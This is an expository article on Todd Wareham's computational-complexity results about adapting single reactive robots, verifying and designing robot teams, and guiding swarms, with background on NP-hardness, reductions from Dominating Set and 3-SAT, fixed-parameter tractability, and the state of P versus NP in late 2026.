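# Todd Wareham on the computational complexity of designing and adapting robots, robot teams and self-modifying software

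## The question, and how complexity theory answers it

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, whatever method one uses. Since 2011 Todd Wareham, a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland, has applied it to the design of artificial agents: single robots, teams of robots, and software that rebuilds itself while it runs. Each design problem starts with a description of a world and a task to perform in it, and sometimes of an existing agent that cannot yet do the task. Wareham asks whether any procedure can quickly turn every such description into an agent that performs the task. The procedure might be carried out by an engineer, natural selection, a learning algorithm, or a planning module inside the robot itself.

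Wareham's co-authors come from computer science, robotics and cognitive science. Johan Kwisthout, Pim Haselager and Iris van Rooij, all at Radboud University Nijmegen, co-wrote the first paper, on adapting a single robot. Andrew Vardy, a roboticist at Memorial, worked on robot teams, and Ronald de Haan of the University of Amsterdam worked on self-modifying software. In *Ignorance is Bliss* (2011), Wareham, Kwisthout and colleagues answered no, "regardless the nature of the adaptation process", unless special conditions hold. Both this answer and the search for special conditions rely on a few ideas from complexity theory.

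### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and reductions

In this work "fast" means polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds a·n^c, where n is the size of the input and a and c are fixed numbers. With c = 2, doubling the input multiplies the bound by four. By contrast, a method that takes 2^n steps takes twice as long with each extra unit of input, and at n = 100 it needs more than 10^30 steps. Mole (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Computational Complexity*, points out that the definition does not require a small exponent, so n^50 also counts as polynomial. This makes negative results stronger, because showing that a problem has no polynomial-time method also rules out an n^50 method.

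The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed list means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is trivial for a computer. Nobody knows a method for finding such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that there are problems into which every problem in NP can be translated. A problem with this property is NP-hard, and a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists, where P is the class of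 problems that have polynomial-time methods.

Wareham typically starts from an NP-hard problem called Dominating Set. The input is a number k and a network of points, some of them connected by lines. The task is to choose k points so that every remaining point is adjacent to at least one of them. For example, four points might be connected in a row, a-b-c-d. With k = 1 there is no solution, because b is not adjacent to d, c is not adjacent to a, and each end point is adjacent to only one other point. With k = 2 there is a solution, because b is adjacent to a and c is adjacent to d. The solution is easy to see in a network this small, but with 1,000 points and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets.

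A reduction shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. To show that designing a robot controller is NP-hard, one writes a fast translation that turns any network and any k into a world and a task, such that a controller for the task exists exactly when the network has a dominating set of size k. Anyone with a fast method for designing controllers could then solve Dominating Set fast by translating the network and checking whether the method finds a controller. For the four-point path, the translation must produce a task that no permitted controller can perform when k = 1, and a task that some permitted controller can perform when k = 2.

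To show that robot design is hard, one must translate Dominating Set into robot design. Translating in the other direction would show only that robot design is no harder than Dominating Set. In *Viable Algorithmic Options for Creating and Adapting Emergent Software Systems*, Wareham and de Haan (2022) describe a common method for constructing reductions, called component design. One part of the constructed input generates candidate solutions, so that choosing a software component, for example, represents choosing a point in the network. Another part checks the candidates, so that the finished system meets its requirements only if the chosen points dominate the network.

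A hardness proof of this kind covers every algorithm, including those that nobody has invented yet. Strictly, though, it is a proof about Turing machines, the abstract computers of the theory, and evolution is not obviously one of those. Wareham and colleagues intend their theorem to apply to evolution and to learning in a brain as well as to a human designer, which requires something like the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. Mole explains this thesis as the assumption that no physical system at a human scale has an exponentially large speed advantage over a Turing machine. Nobody can prove it, and quantum mechanics is the one likely source of exceptions, but Mole considers it a safe assumption for brains.

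NP-hardness also rules out less than the word "intractable" suggests. Wareham, in the undergraduate lecture *How We Move*, compares it to a contract with several conditions. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can be polynomial-time, deterministic, and sure to give the best output for all inputs. An algorithm that fails one of these conditions may still exist. "For all inputs" is a demanding condition because theorists build the inputs in a hardness proof to be hard. Mole gives the example of Tetris, whose hardness proof translates logic problems into sequences of blocks. The proof does not show how hard it is to play well on the random sequences that players actually get.

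### Fixed-parameter tractability

One way to handle an NP-hard problem is to look for aspects of the input that stay small in practice. A parameter is any measurable aspect of the input, such as k in Dominating Set, the number of robots in a team, or the number of kinds of square that a robot can tell apart. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves every input of size n in time f(k)·n^c, where c is a constant and f may be any function of k alone. The running time may then grow steeply with k, but for any fixed k it grows only polynomially with n. The definition extends to several parameters, with f depending on all of them.

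Trying every set of k points in a network takes roughly n^k steps, which is far worse than f(k) × n^c because k is in the exponent of n. If k = 10 and n = 1,000, n^k is 10^30, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 30 trillion years. With f(k) = 2^k and c = 2, f(k) × n^c is 1,024 × 1,000,000, or about a billion steps, which the same computer finishes in about a second. Doubling n multiplies n^k by 1,024 but 2^k × n^2 by only 4.

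However, the definition places no limit on how fast f can grow. If f(k) = 2^(2^k), then f(10) already has 309 digits. Wareham and de Haan therefore recommend such algorithms for parameters with very small values, particularly when f is well-behaved, such as 1.2 raised to the sum of the parameters.

The counterpart of NP-hardness is W[2]-hardness. A problem is W[2]-hard for a parameter if Dominating Set, with k as its parameter, can be translated into it while keeping the new parameter below some function of k. An f(k)·n^c algorithm for the new problem would then yield one for Dominating Set.

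Wareham's problems usually have many parameters, and the question of tractability arises for every combination of them. Six parameters give 63 combinations. Two rules, both from Wareham's doctoral thesis of 1999, save most of the labour:

- Tractability survives adding parameters to the set. An algorithm that needs only k to be small still works when a second parameter m is small too.
- Intractability survives removing parameters from the set. If no algorithm is fast even when k and m are both small, none is fast when only k is.

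A theorist therefore tries to prove tractability for the smallest possible set of parameters and intractability for the largest, since the rules extend these results to other sets. Wareham and de Haan also use a rule that links NP-hardness to fixed-parameter intractability. If a problem stays NP-hard even when some parameters are constant, for example when every team has exactly two robots, it cannot be fixed-parameter tractable for those parameters unless P = NP, because f(k)·n^c is polynomial in n once k is constant.

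### The assumptions, and P versus NP in December 2026

These hardness results are conditional. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. W[2]-hardness rules out an f(k)·n^c algorithm only if FPT ≠ W[2], where FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. The second assumption is stronger, since P = NP would make Dominating Set solvable in polynomial time for every k.

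Results about randomized methods also assume that P = BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time method with access to coin flips can solve with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as desired. If P = BPP, every problem in BPP can also be solved in polynomial time without coin flips, so a reliable polynomial-time randomized method for an NP-hard problem would again imply P = NP.

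P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he still believed P ≠ NP and that no proof would come "in my lifetime by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and Fortnow sees no good approach to that. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch gives reasons to believe P ≠ NP without a proof in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems (those that are NP-hard and themselves in NP) and found none. Gasarch gives more weight to the fact that a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

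AI systems settled several related questions in the autumn of 2026. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about computation that uses only addition and multiplication. Scott Aaronson recalls in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that theorists had considered it a "warmup" for the main problem since the late 1970s. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why it does not settle P versus NP: circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computation, so limits on these circuits need not apply more generally. The proof gives no technique for handling general computation, and Fortnow concludes that an answer to P versus NP "remains far out of reach".

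In October, OpenAI disproved a conjecture closer to Wareham's assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas with n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Anthropic followed with *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. That is still very far from polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

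The refutation of ETH removed one argument for FPT ≠ W[2]. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) recounts, and FPT ≠ W[1] in turn implies FPT ≠ W[2]. FPT ≠ W[2] could still be true without ETH, and Fortnow makes the same point about the other consequences of ETH in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithms don't help anyone with a real problem. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

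P = BPP gained a little indirect support from OpenAI's proof that randomness adds nothing to computation with very little memory, one of the results listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). P = BPP does not follow from this theorem, which concerns computation with limited memory rather than limited time.

### Agent design before 2011

Other researchers studied how hard it is to design an agent before Wareham did. Bart Selman showed in 1994 that it is NP-hard to devise a reactive plan, one that prescribes an immediate response to each situation, for a given planning task. From 2000, Michael Wooldridge, Paul Dunne and colleagues studied agent design in a more abstract setting, asking whether any agent can succeed at a given task in a given environment. They considered achievement tasks, in which the agent must bring about one of a set of goal states, and maintenance tasks,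 in which it must avoid a set of bad states. Dunne, Michael Laurence and Wooldridge proved in 2003 that designing reactive agents for such tasks is NP-hard. In the same year, Iain Stewart classified many variants of the problem. Some can be solved in polynomial time, while theorists believe others are harder than any problem in NP.

Wareham and colleagues objected that these models were extremely general, so that the hardness "may be due more to the formalisms used" than to anything about adapting an agent. If a special case is hard, every problem that contains it is also hard, because a method for the general problem would solve the special case too. But a general problem can be hard even when some of its special cases are easy. An environment that can respond in almost any way to an agent's actions can encode almost any puzzle, so the difficulty of designing an agent for it is not surprising,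 and a roboticist whose machine has to cross a plain room learns little from the proof. A very abstract model also leaves a designer with little to adjust. If the agent is only a mapping from situations to actions, one cannot ask whether fewer sensors or simpler rules would make it easier to design.

Wareham and colleagues chose a very simple model, in which the world is an unchanging map of squares and the robot has a few explicit, countable parts. Hardness results for this model also hold for richer worlds that contain it as a special case, and each part of the model can serve as a parameter in the analysis. They acknowledge that the positive results generalize less well, because a seemingly harmless change to the world, the task or the robot can break an assumption that a fast algorithm depends on.

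## Adapting a single reactive robot to a task

Many robots combine a slow planning module with a fast reactive controller, which chooses each action based on current sensor readings. When conditions change, the planning module may have to modify the controller. Working systems such as the Autonomous Robot Architecture (AuRA) already did this in particular situations, and Wareham and colleagues wanted to know how far this success could extend to other tasks and worlds.

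### The robot, its world and the two problems

The world is a finite map of squares. Each square is either free or an obstacle, and each has a square-type, such as grass, gravel or wall. The robot moves one square at a time to the north, south, east or west. Its task is to get from any free square to any other. A special square-type marks the destination, and the route need not be the shortest.

The robot's sensors reach a fixed number of squares in every direction, up to the nearest obstacle. For each square-type, they report only whether a square of that type is within reach. They give no direction, distance or count, so two gravel squares to the north produce the same reading as one gravel square to the south.

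The controller is a simplified version of the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced in 1986. It is an ordered stack of layers, each with one of the four moves and a trigger, a logical formula such as "gravel in reach and no wall in reach". When the formula is true, the layer outputs its move. A layer may also have links to lower layers, each of which blocks or overrides the lower layer's output. A layer with such links affects the robot only through them. Among the layers without links to lower ones, the highest one with an output determines the move. Wareham's example is a robot "cockroach" with behaviours for wandering, avoiding and hiding.

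Wareham and colleagues define two problems that both start with a world, a controller that cannot yet make every journey in it, and two whole numbers, s and l.

- **Adaptation by reconfiguration.** The input also includes a library of ready-made layers. The task is to produce a controller that can make every journey, by adding at most l layers from the library and adding or deleting at most s links.
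- **Adaptation by design.** There is no library. The l new layers may have any triggers, as long as no formula is longer than a limit f.

In both problems, new layers can go anywhere in the order. If no permitted set of changes works, a correct algorithm reports that none exists.

### The five results

Both problems are NP-hard (Result 1). The proofs use an empty library and set l to zero, so the problems remain NP-hard even if only the links between existing layers can be changed.

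Checking a controller is easy, so the difficulty lies in finding one. Wareham and colleagues point out that a reactive robot always makes the same move on the same square. If it returns to a square it has already visited on a journey, it will repeat the same loop forever. To check a controller, one therefore follows the robot for at most as many moves as there are squares, for each pair of start and destination.

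The other four results concern fixed-parameter tractability. The parameters are the number of square-types, the number of layers in the finished controller, the maximum formula length f, the number of link changes s, the number of added layers l and, for reconfiguration, the size of the library. Results 2 and 4 show that a small controller and few changes are not enough to make adaptation tractable. Engineers had built successful subsumption robots with ten or fewer layers, adding and testing the layers one at a time, which might have suggested otherwise.

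| Parameters that are small | Reconfiguration | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Link changes, formula length, added layers, library size | Intractable (Result 2) | No library |
| Link changes, formula length, added layers, total layers | Intractable (Result 2) | Intractable (Result 4) |
| Total layers, library size | Tractable (Result 3) | No library |
| Square-types | Tractable (Result 3) | Undecided |
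| Square-types, formula length | Tractable (follows from Result 3) | Tractable (Result 5) |

These results settle all 63 combinations of the six parameters for reconfiguration, of which 40 are tractable and 23 are not. Design has five parameters and 31 combinations, of which 8 are tractable, 15 are intractable and 8 remain open. The open combinations are those that include the number of square-types but not the formula length.

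The size of the library matters because it determines how many selections there are to try. A ten-layer robot with no library and three permitted link changes has fewer than 120,000 possible rewirings, which a computer can check one by one. But there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten layers from a library of 1,000. Wareham and colleagues doubt that roboticists will find much use for the tractable case with few layers and a small library, since such a robot can have only a few behaviours. They consider the result about square-types more interesting.

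### A maze that encodes Dominating Set

In *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks*, Wareham (2022) gives a simpler construction than the 2011 proofs, one that clearly shows where the hardness comes from. The robot detects only the type of the square it is standing on. Its designer chooses rules from a library that contains one rule for each point in a network. Each rule moves the robot east when it is on a square of that point's type. The robot can have at most k of these rules, plus a default rule to move north when no other rule applies.

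The maze has one column for each point in the network. A point's column contains a marked square for the point itself and one for each of its neighbours, and the remaining squares are blank. The robot starts at the bottom of the first column and has to reach the top right corner of the maze, just beyond the last point's column. It moves up a column until it steps on a square for which it has an east rule, and then crosses into the next column. The marked squares in each column are higher up than those in the column to its left, so the robot always enters the next column below all of its marked squares. If the robot has no rule for any marked square in a column, it moves up to the edge of the map and gets no further east.

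For the four-point path a-b-c-d, the maze works as follows:

| Column | Marked squares, from the bottom | Robot with a rule for b | Robot with rules for b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b | Crosses on b | Crosses on b |
| b | a, b, c | Crosses on b | Crosses on b |
| c | b, c, d | Crosses on b | Crosses on b |
| d | c, d | Fails | Crosses on c |

No other single rule works. A robot with only the rule for a fails in column c, and a robot with only the rule for c or d fails in column a. A robot with the rules for both b and c succeeds, as does one with the rules for both a and d. In general, the robot gets through exactly when every column contains at least one of its k points, meaning these points form a dominating set. Choosing the rules is therefore at least as hard as Dominating Set. The limit of k rules matters because a robot with an east rule for every point would cross any such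 maze.

The 2011 proof uses the same idea with links instead of rules. In the submitted version, the robot follows a ring-shaped track clockwise. The north side has one block of wall squares for each point in the network, and each block displays the types of that point and its neighbours. The robot starts with one layer per point, which moves it east when that point's type is within reach, but a higher layer blocks them all. No other layer can move the robot forward in the middle of a block, so it gets stuck there. The adapter may delete at most k links, and each deletion unblocks one point's layer. The robot can complete the circuit exactly when the unblocked layers correspond to a dominating set.

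This construction also explains the first row of the table of results. The number of link changes is k, every formula contains a single sensor test, and the library is empty, so all three quantities stay small when k is small, however large the network is. To get the second row, Wareham and colleagues move the point layers into the library and let the adapter add k of them, so the finished robot has at most k + 6 layers. The number of square-types grows with the network in every version, because each point needs its own.

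### Why ignorance helps

If the robot can distinguish only a few square-types, it can have only a limited number of distinct layers. With e square-types there are 2^e possible sensor readings, since each type is either within reach or not. A trigger is true or false for each reading, so there are 2^(2^e) possible triggers. Each trigger can go with any of the four moves, which gives at most 4·2^(2^e) distinct layers. Wareham and colleagues use this bound in their proof of Result 3. They assume that no two layers in a controller or library have equivalent triggers and the same move, so the bound applies to the size of both.

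The following figures illustrate the bound:

| Square-types | Sensor readings | Possible triggers | Distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 262,144 |

None of these numbers depends on the size of the map, so an algorithm can try every possible controller, and the map affects only the time to check each one, which is polynomial. This is enough for fixed-parameter tractability, but even with two square-types, the worst case would take far too long on any computer. Each pair of layers can have a blocking link, an overriding link or no link, so a controller with 64 layers has 3^2016 possible arrangements of links, a number with 962 digits. Result 3 shows that the steep growth comes from the number of square-types, not the size of the map, but a usable method would need a better algorithm or a robot with few layers.

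A similar count seems to settle the eight undecided cases for design. One can write any trigger over e square-types as a list of the readings that should activate it, which takes at most e·2^e sensor tests. Raising f, the limit on formula length, beyond roughly this length therefore allows no new triggers. If e is small, the useful range of f is small too, so a small number of square-types should be enough to make design tractable as well.

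Wareham and colleagues point out that the number of square-types can describe either the world or the robot, because the model assumes error-free sensing. The world may have few features that matter for the task, or the robot's sensors may distinguish few of them. The researchers expect simple organisms with low sensory sensitivity to adapt quickly to an environment, if they can adapt to it at all. The researchers think human perception may rely on simple patterns, which correspond to short formulas, but that humans probably distinguish too many features to benefit from this result. Whether a short sensor range would also make adaptation tractable was an open question in 2011.

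Tractability means that a fast method gives the right answer, which may be that no adaptation exists. For example, going round a rectangular track requires moves in all four directions. A robot that can detect only one square-type has two possible readings, present and absent, so it moves in at most two directions and cannot get round the track, whatever its layers and links. Fewer square-types make the search easier, but they also reduce the number of tasks to which the robot can be adapted.

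### Engineers, evolution and learning

The two problems specify only what the adapter starts with and what it must produce. This is the basis for the claim that they are hard for engineers, evolution, development and learning alike. The claim also assumes that a Turing machine can simulate any of these processes with at most a polynomial slowdown.

However, the 2011 theorem is about methods that always give the correct answer, and evolution depends on chance. In *Putting it together*, Wareham and Vardy (2017) considered randomized algorithms for a related problem, the design of robots that build structures. They proved that if P ≠ NP and P = BPP, no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can solve this problem with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Each such algorithm must therefore succeed less than two thirds of the time on some inputs, though it may do much better on others. Their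 conclusion that evolutionary algorithms will fail at least a third of the time is stronger than the theorem supports.

For the navigation task, a stronger conclusion holds because controllers are easy to check. Under the same two assumptions, for any fast evolutionary search there are inputs that have a working controller but on which the search has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one. If its chance were at least one in a thousand on every solvable input, running it 5,000 times and checking each result would miss an existing solution less than 1% of the time. That would be a fast, reliable randomized method for an NP-hard problem, which the assumptions rule out.

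Using a different type of controller does not seem to make the problem easier either. In *Viable Algorithmic Options for Designing Reactive Robot Swarms* (2018), Wareham and Vardy extended their hardness results for swarms to any reactive controller that meets two simple conditions, including feed-forward neural networks. These results cover swarms that move in discrete steps on a grid.

The claim about adapters holds for anything that has to solve the problem as Wareham and colleagues define it, which natural selection does not have to do. Natural selection acts on a population in a particular environment, it can change the sensors as well as the controller, and many populations go extinct. An engineer can also fit a better sensor or ask for a higher limit on the number of changes. The theorem rules out an adapter that is fast and succeeds in every world where success is possible. It is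 compatible with evolution and engineers having produced many well-adapted agents, and it does not show how often hard cases arise in practice.

### From the toy world to richer ones

No real robot operates in a motionless grid with perfect sensors. Wareham and colleagues call their worlds, tasks and architectures "admittedly unrealistic" but argue that more realistic ones include them as special cases and are therefore at least as hard. For example, a static world is a dynamic world in which nothing moves, and a fully observable world is a partially observable one with nothing hidden. Wareham and Vardy apply the same argument to controllers that choose their actions at random, since a deterministic rule is a random one with probability 1, and to imprecise sensors and motors, since a general model of error includes the case of no error.

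This argument works only if the richer problem contains the simple one. In *Environmental Sensing Options for Robot Teams*, Wareham and Vardy (2022) acknowledge that continuous space and robots that act without a common clock are not generalizations of their model. Making a problem continuous can even make it easier. Integer programming, the problem of finding the best whole-number solution to a set of linear constraints, is NP-hard in general but solvable in polynomial time if fractions are allowed. Wareham and Vardy write that "we don't know yet" whether the conclusions of their 2022 analysis apply to real robots, though they conjecture that they do.

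Even where the argument works, parts of the richer problem may still be easy. For example, a class of problems that includes robots with and without radio contact is hard if the cases without radio are hard, but there may still be a fast method for designing robots that always have radio contact.

Tractability carries over less reliably. The 2011 algorithms do work for any task and world in which one can check a candidate controller in polynomial time, since they do little more than list the candidates and check each one. But they also rely on the number of possible layers being small, and a better sensor alone can make that number large.

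The robots in Wareham and Vardy's 2022 paper can sense the type of the square at each position within range, whereas the 2011 robots sense only which types are present somewhere in range. The number of possible readings therefore depends on the range of the sensors as well as the number of types. With five square-types and a range of one square, a robot observes five positions and has up to 3,125 possible readings. With a range of two squares, it observes 13 positions and has up to about 1.2 billion.

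Wareham and Vardy used this to rebuild the maze with only five square-types. They replaced each marked square with a row of squares and used the distance between two markers in the row to show which point of the network the row represents. Choosing the robot's rules from a library is then fixed-parameter intractable even though the number of square-types is constant, the robot has a single state and each formula has length three. The sensors' range has to grow with the network so that the robot can measure the distance between the markers.

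## Checking, designing and reconfiguring teams of robots

A single reactive robot is easy to check, because once it returns to a square it repeats the same loop. A team repeats itself only when its robots return to an earlier arrangement, and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the team. On a map of 120 squares, one robot has 120 possible positions, but there are more than 10^32 ways to place 41 identical robots. Simulating a team until it repeats could therefore take far too long.

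### Verification

Verification means deciding whether a given team will perform a given task in a given world. In *Exploring Algorithmic Options for the Efficient Design and Reconfiguration of Reactive Robot Swarms* (2015), Wareham constructed a team that takes exponentially many steps to simulate. The robots all move at once, and the task fails if two of them try to enter the same square. The team works as a binary counter, with the robots' positions representing digits and carries, and counts up from 0 until every digit is 1. A counter with n digits needs 2n + 1 robots, a world of (n + 4) × 5 squares and more than 2^n − 1 steps. With n = 20, 41 robots on 120 squares take more than a million steps. With n = 40, 81 robots on 220 squares take more than a trillion.

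Simulation can be slow, as this example shows, and in the 2022 paper on teams Wareham proved that no other method of verification is fast on all inputs either, unless P = NP. The example alone doesn't prove this, because it is easy to predict where a counter will end up without simulating it. The proof translates 3-SAT into verification. The input to 3-SAT is a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. In the translation, a team of robots counts through all the possible choices, and another robot steps sideways if a choice satisfies the formula. Any fast way to predict whether that robot will ever step sideways could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

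The result holds even if all the robots have the same controller, have only one internal state (and so no memory), and never change their surroundings. An earlier version of the proof needed five kinds of robot. Wareham merged their rules into one controller and gave each kind's part of the map its own square-type, so the type of square a robot stands on determines which rules apply.

Wareham and Vardy proved in *Putting it together*, published in *Swarm Intelligence*, that even one robot is hard to check if it can change the squares around it. The squares can serve as the tape of a Turing machine and the robot as the head that reads and writes on it, so predicting what the robot will do is as hard as predicting what a computer program with limited memory will do.

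For their design problems, Wareham and co-authors therefore consider only teams that finish within a polynomial number of steps. In the later papers the limit is 10·(E + Q)^3 steps, where E is the number of squares and Q the number of states per robot. One-state robots on 220 squares get about 108 million steps, far too few for the 40-digit counter. Earlier papers had made the factor and the exponent part of the input. Wareham, de Haan and colleagues identified this as a flaw in *Swarm Control for Distributed Construction* (2020). An exponent of a million has only 20 binary digits, so a short input could allow an extremely long run. The hardness results still hold after the correction, because the constructions work with small fixed values for the factor and the exponent.

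### Choosing positions, controllers and worlds

The limit on run length makes every candidate team quick to check, so any remaining difficulty lies in finding a good one. The task in Wareham's 2015 paper is to move a team from one arrangement to another. The designer selects robots from a library of complete controllers and decides where in a starting area to put them. This design problem is NP-hard even if the world has only five square-types and the library contains a single four-layer controller, which leaves only the robots' starting positions to choose.

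The proof again uses Dominating Set. The world has one column and one row for each point in the network. In each point's row, the squares in that point's column and its neighbours' columns are marked. A robot can climb into the next row if the square directly above it is marked or if another robot has already climbed, so one robot below a mark is enough to bring the whole team up a row. For the four-point path a-b-c-d, robots that start in columns b and c reach the top, because each row has a mark in at least one of these columns. A single robot in column b gets stuck below the row for d. In general, k robots reach the top exactly when their starting columns correspond to a dominating set.

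Reconfiguring an existing team is NP-hard even for a team of one robot. In one construction, the robot already has a layer for every point, a second layer blocks each of these, and the designer may delete k of the blocking layers. Wareham concludes that a free choice of starting positions can make design about as hard as a free choice of changes to the controllers.

None of the twelve parameters in the 2015 analysis makes any of these problems tractable on its own, but some combinations do. Selecting a team is fixed-parameter tractable if both the library and the starting area are small. With three controllers and ten starting squares, each square can hold one of three robots or none, so there are 4^10, or about a million, candidates regardless of the size of the map. A small starting area also suffices if there are few square-types and the robots' sensors have a short range, because these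 limit the number of distinct controllers. For reconfiguration, few square-types and a short range help if the team is small.

In *Putting it together*, Wareham and Vardy turned from navigation to construction. Their robots can change the type of the square they are on or of an adjacent square, and must create a given pattern. In one example, which resembles painting a lane divider on a road, nine identical robots start in a row between two parallel walls. Each moves back and forth between the walls until it detects a painted square directly to its east. It then paints its own square, steps aside and leaves toward the east. The line starts from one painted square at the eastern end and grows westward as each robot paints its square.

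A designer can look for a controller that suits a given environment or for an environment that suits a given controller, as operators do when they guide a swarm with markers. Both problems are intractable even for one robot with a single state that must build a single square. In the proof for environment design, a column of squares represents the values of the variables in a 3-SAT formula. A robot at the bottom of the column builds the required square only if these values satisfy the formula, so designing the environment means solving 3-SAT.

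Mesam Timmar and Wareham combined the two tasks in 2019, as Wareham and Vardy recount in *Environmental Sensing Options for Robot Teams*. The designer chooses controllers from a library and lays out the environment too. This is intractable even if the library contains only one controller, because the environment still offers enough choice. For the three problems in this table, the known tractable cases all require a small environment:

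| What the designer chooses | Tractable if all of these are small |
|---|---|
| A controller, written from scratch | States per robot, squares in the environment, square-types |
| An environment | Squares in the environment, square-types |
| An environment and a team from a library | Controllers in the library, squares in the environment, square-types |

Restricting only the size of the environment or only the number of square-types does not make environment design tractable. The tractable cases also assume that the robots move synchronously. The 2018 analysis gives no tractable cases for robots that move at arbitrary times, because such a team can act in exponentially many different orders.

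### One type of controller or two

One design task that is easy in general is choosing a complete controller from a library and giving it to every robot. With 30 controllers there are only 30 possible teams, and trying them all takes polynomial time. This does not contradict the 2015 result about identical robots, because in that problem the designer also chooses the starting squares. Here the robots fill the whole starting area, so there is only one way to arrange identical robots in it.

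A team is homogeneous if all its robots have the same type of controller, and heterogeneous if it has two or more types. In the 2022 paper on teams, Wareham proved that choosing a team with two types of controller is NP-hard, even when each robot has only one state and never changes its surroundings. With two types, there are about a million ways to assign controllers to 20 robots and about 10^18 ways to assign them to 60. The result matters in practice because, as Wareham notes, many roboticists now favour heterogeneous teams of simple robots.

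The large number of assignments does not in itself make the problem hard. Suppose an engineer wants to connect 20 towns with as little cable as possible, a problem known as Minimum Spanning Tree. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to connect the towns without loops, but the engineer can ignore nearly all of them by repeatedly adding the shortest remaining link that does not close a loop. Wareham cites Minimum Spanning Tree to show that a large search space does not prove a problem intractable, since an algorithm may be able to exploit the structure of that space.

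A reduction from 3-SAT shows that no such shortcut works for every heterogeneous team, unless P = NP. Each robot represents a variable, and its controller represents the variable's value, true or false. Each lower row of the map represents a clause, and all the robots can reach the top exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. Two extra robots, one of which must be "true" and the other "false", guarantee that the team contains both types.

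The easy case also requires a library of complete controllers. If the library contains individual rules instead, designing even a homogeneous team is NP-hard, as the maze in the previous section shows. A library of 30 controllers gives 30 candidates, but there are about 30 million ways to choose ten rules from 30.

This boundary also holds for a different kind of sensor. In *The Computational Complexity of Designing Scalar-Field Sensing Robot Teams and Environments*, Wareham and Vardy (2021) considered robots that sense something like a smell. They published the proofs in the 2022 paper on environmental sensing. The smell weakens steadily with distance from its source. A robot can measure its strength on the current square and compare it with the strength on adjacent squares. If the strength is 5 at the source and falls by 1 per square, a reading of 2 means the source is three squares away,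 and comparing adjacent squares shows the direction.

Smells of the same kind add up, so two sources can produce a misleading reading. In their proofs, Wareham and Vardy had to spread the sources out over larger worlds, and they expect robots that rely on smell to need more states than robots with vision. A simpler sense does not necessarily make a team easier to design. With either sense, choosing one controller for the whole team is easy, but choosing two is NP-hard. For robots with vision, choosing a team is also tractable if the team is small and its robots have few states, a short sensor range and few square-types to distinguish. Wareham and Vardy found no similar result for smell, because they had no comparable way to limit the number of distinct controllers.

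### Methods that are usually correct

Designers may be satisfied with a method that occasionally fails. Wareham considered three weaker guarantees for verification, for assembling a controller from rules and for choosing a heterogeneous team. Given the assumptions in the table, no method can offer any of them for all inputs:

| Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Always fast, and wrong on at most a polynomial number of inputs of each size | P ≠ NP |
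| Always fast, and correct with probability at least 2/3 on every input | P ≠ NP and P = BPP |
| Always correct, and fast on average over its own random choices | P ≠ NP and P = BPP |

Wareham counts evolutionary algorithms among the methods that the second row rules out. These algorithms improve a population of candidates by random variation and selection, and they can fail to find a good team even if one exists. The limit on run length makes candidate teams quick to check, so the previous section's argument about repeated searches also applies to the two design problems. It implies that a fast evolutionary search has only a tiny chance of success on some solvable inputs.

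These results rule out fewer imperfect methods than the phrase "usually correct" might suggest. There are about 10^30 possible inputs of 100 bits, and a limit of n^3 errors would allow a method to fail on only a million of them. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast method that fails on one input in a billion. The probability of 2/3 has to hold on every input, so an evolutionary algorithm could fall short of it on some inputs and still succeed on nearly every team that roboticists want.

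Wareham also concedes in the 2015 paper that methods already in use may work well because they exploit restrictions that nobody has identified. Wareham and Vardy suggest that this may be true of Justin Werfel and Radhika Nagpal's algorithms, which quickly produce controllers for robots that build certain kinds of structure. Engineers who do not know what these restrictions are may not notice when a new task violates them. The design process might then become extremely slow, or the robots might fail.

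### Human operators

Human operators often step in when a swarm of robots gets into difficulty. In *Swarm Control for Distributed Construction* (ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction, March 2023), Wareham, de Haan, Vardy and van Rooij studied how hard it is to decide what the operator should do. The operator may replace robots' controllers with others from a library, change squares in the environment, or temporarily take over some robots as leaders and move them. Finding the right interventions is intractable in general for each method, even if the operator makes them all at the start and knows that a solution exists. The exception is replacing controllers at the start so that every robot has the same one, because the operator can try each controller in the library.

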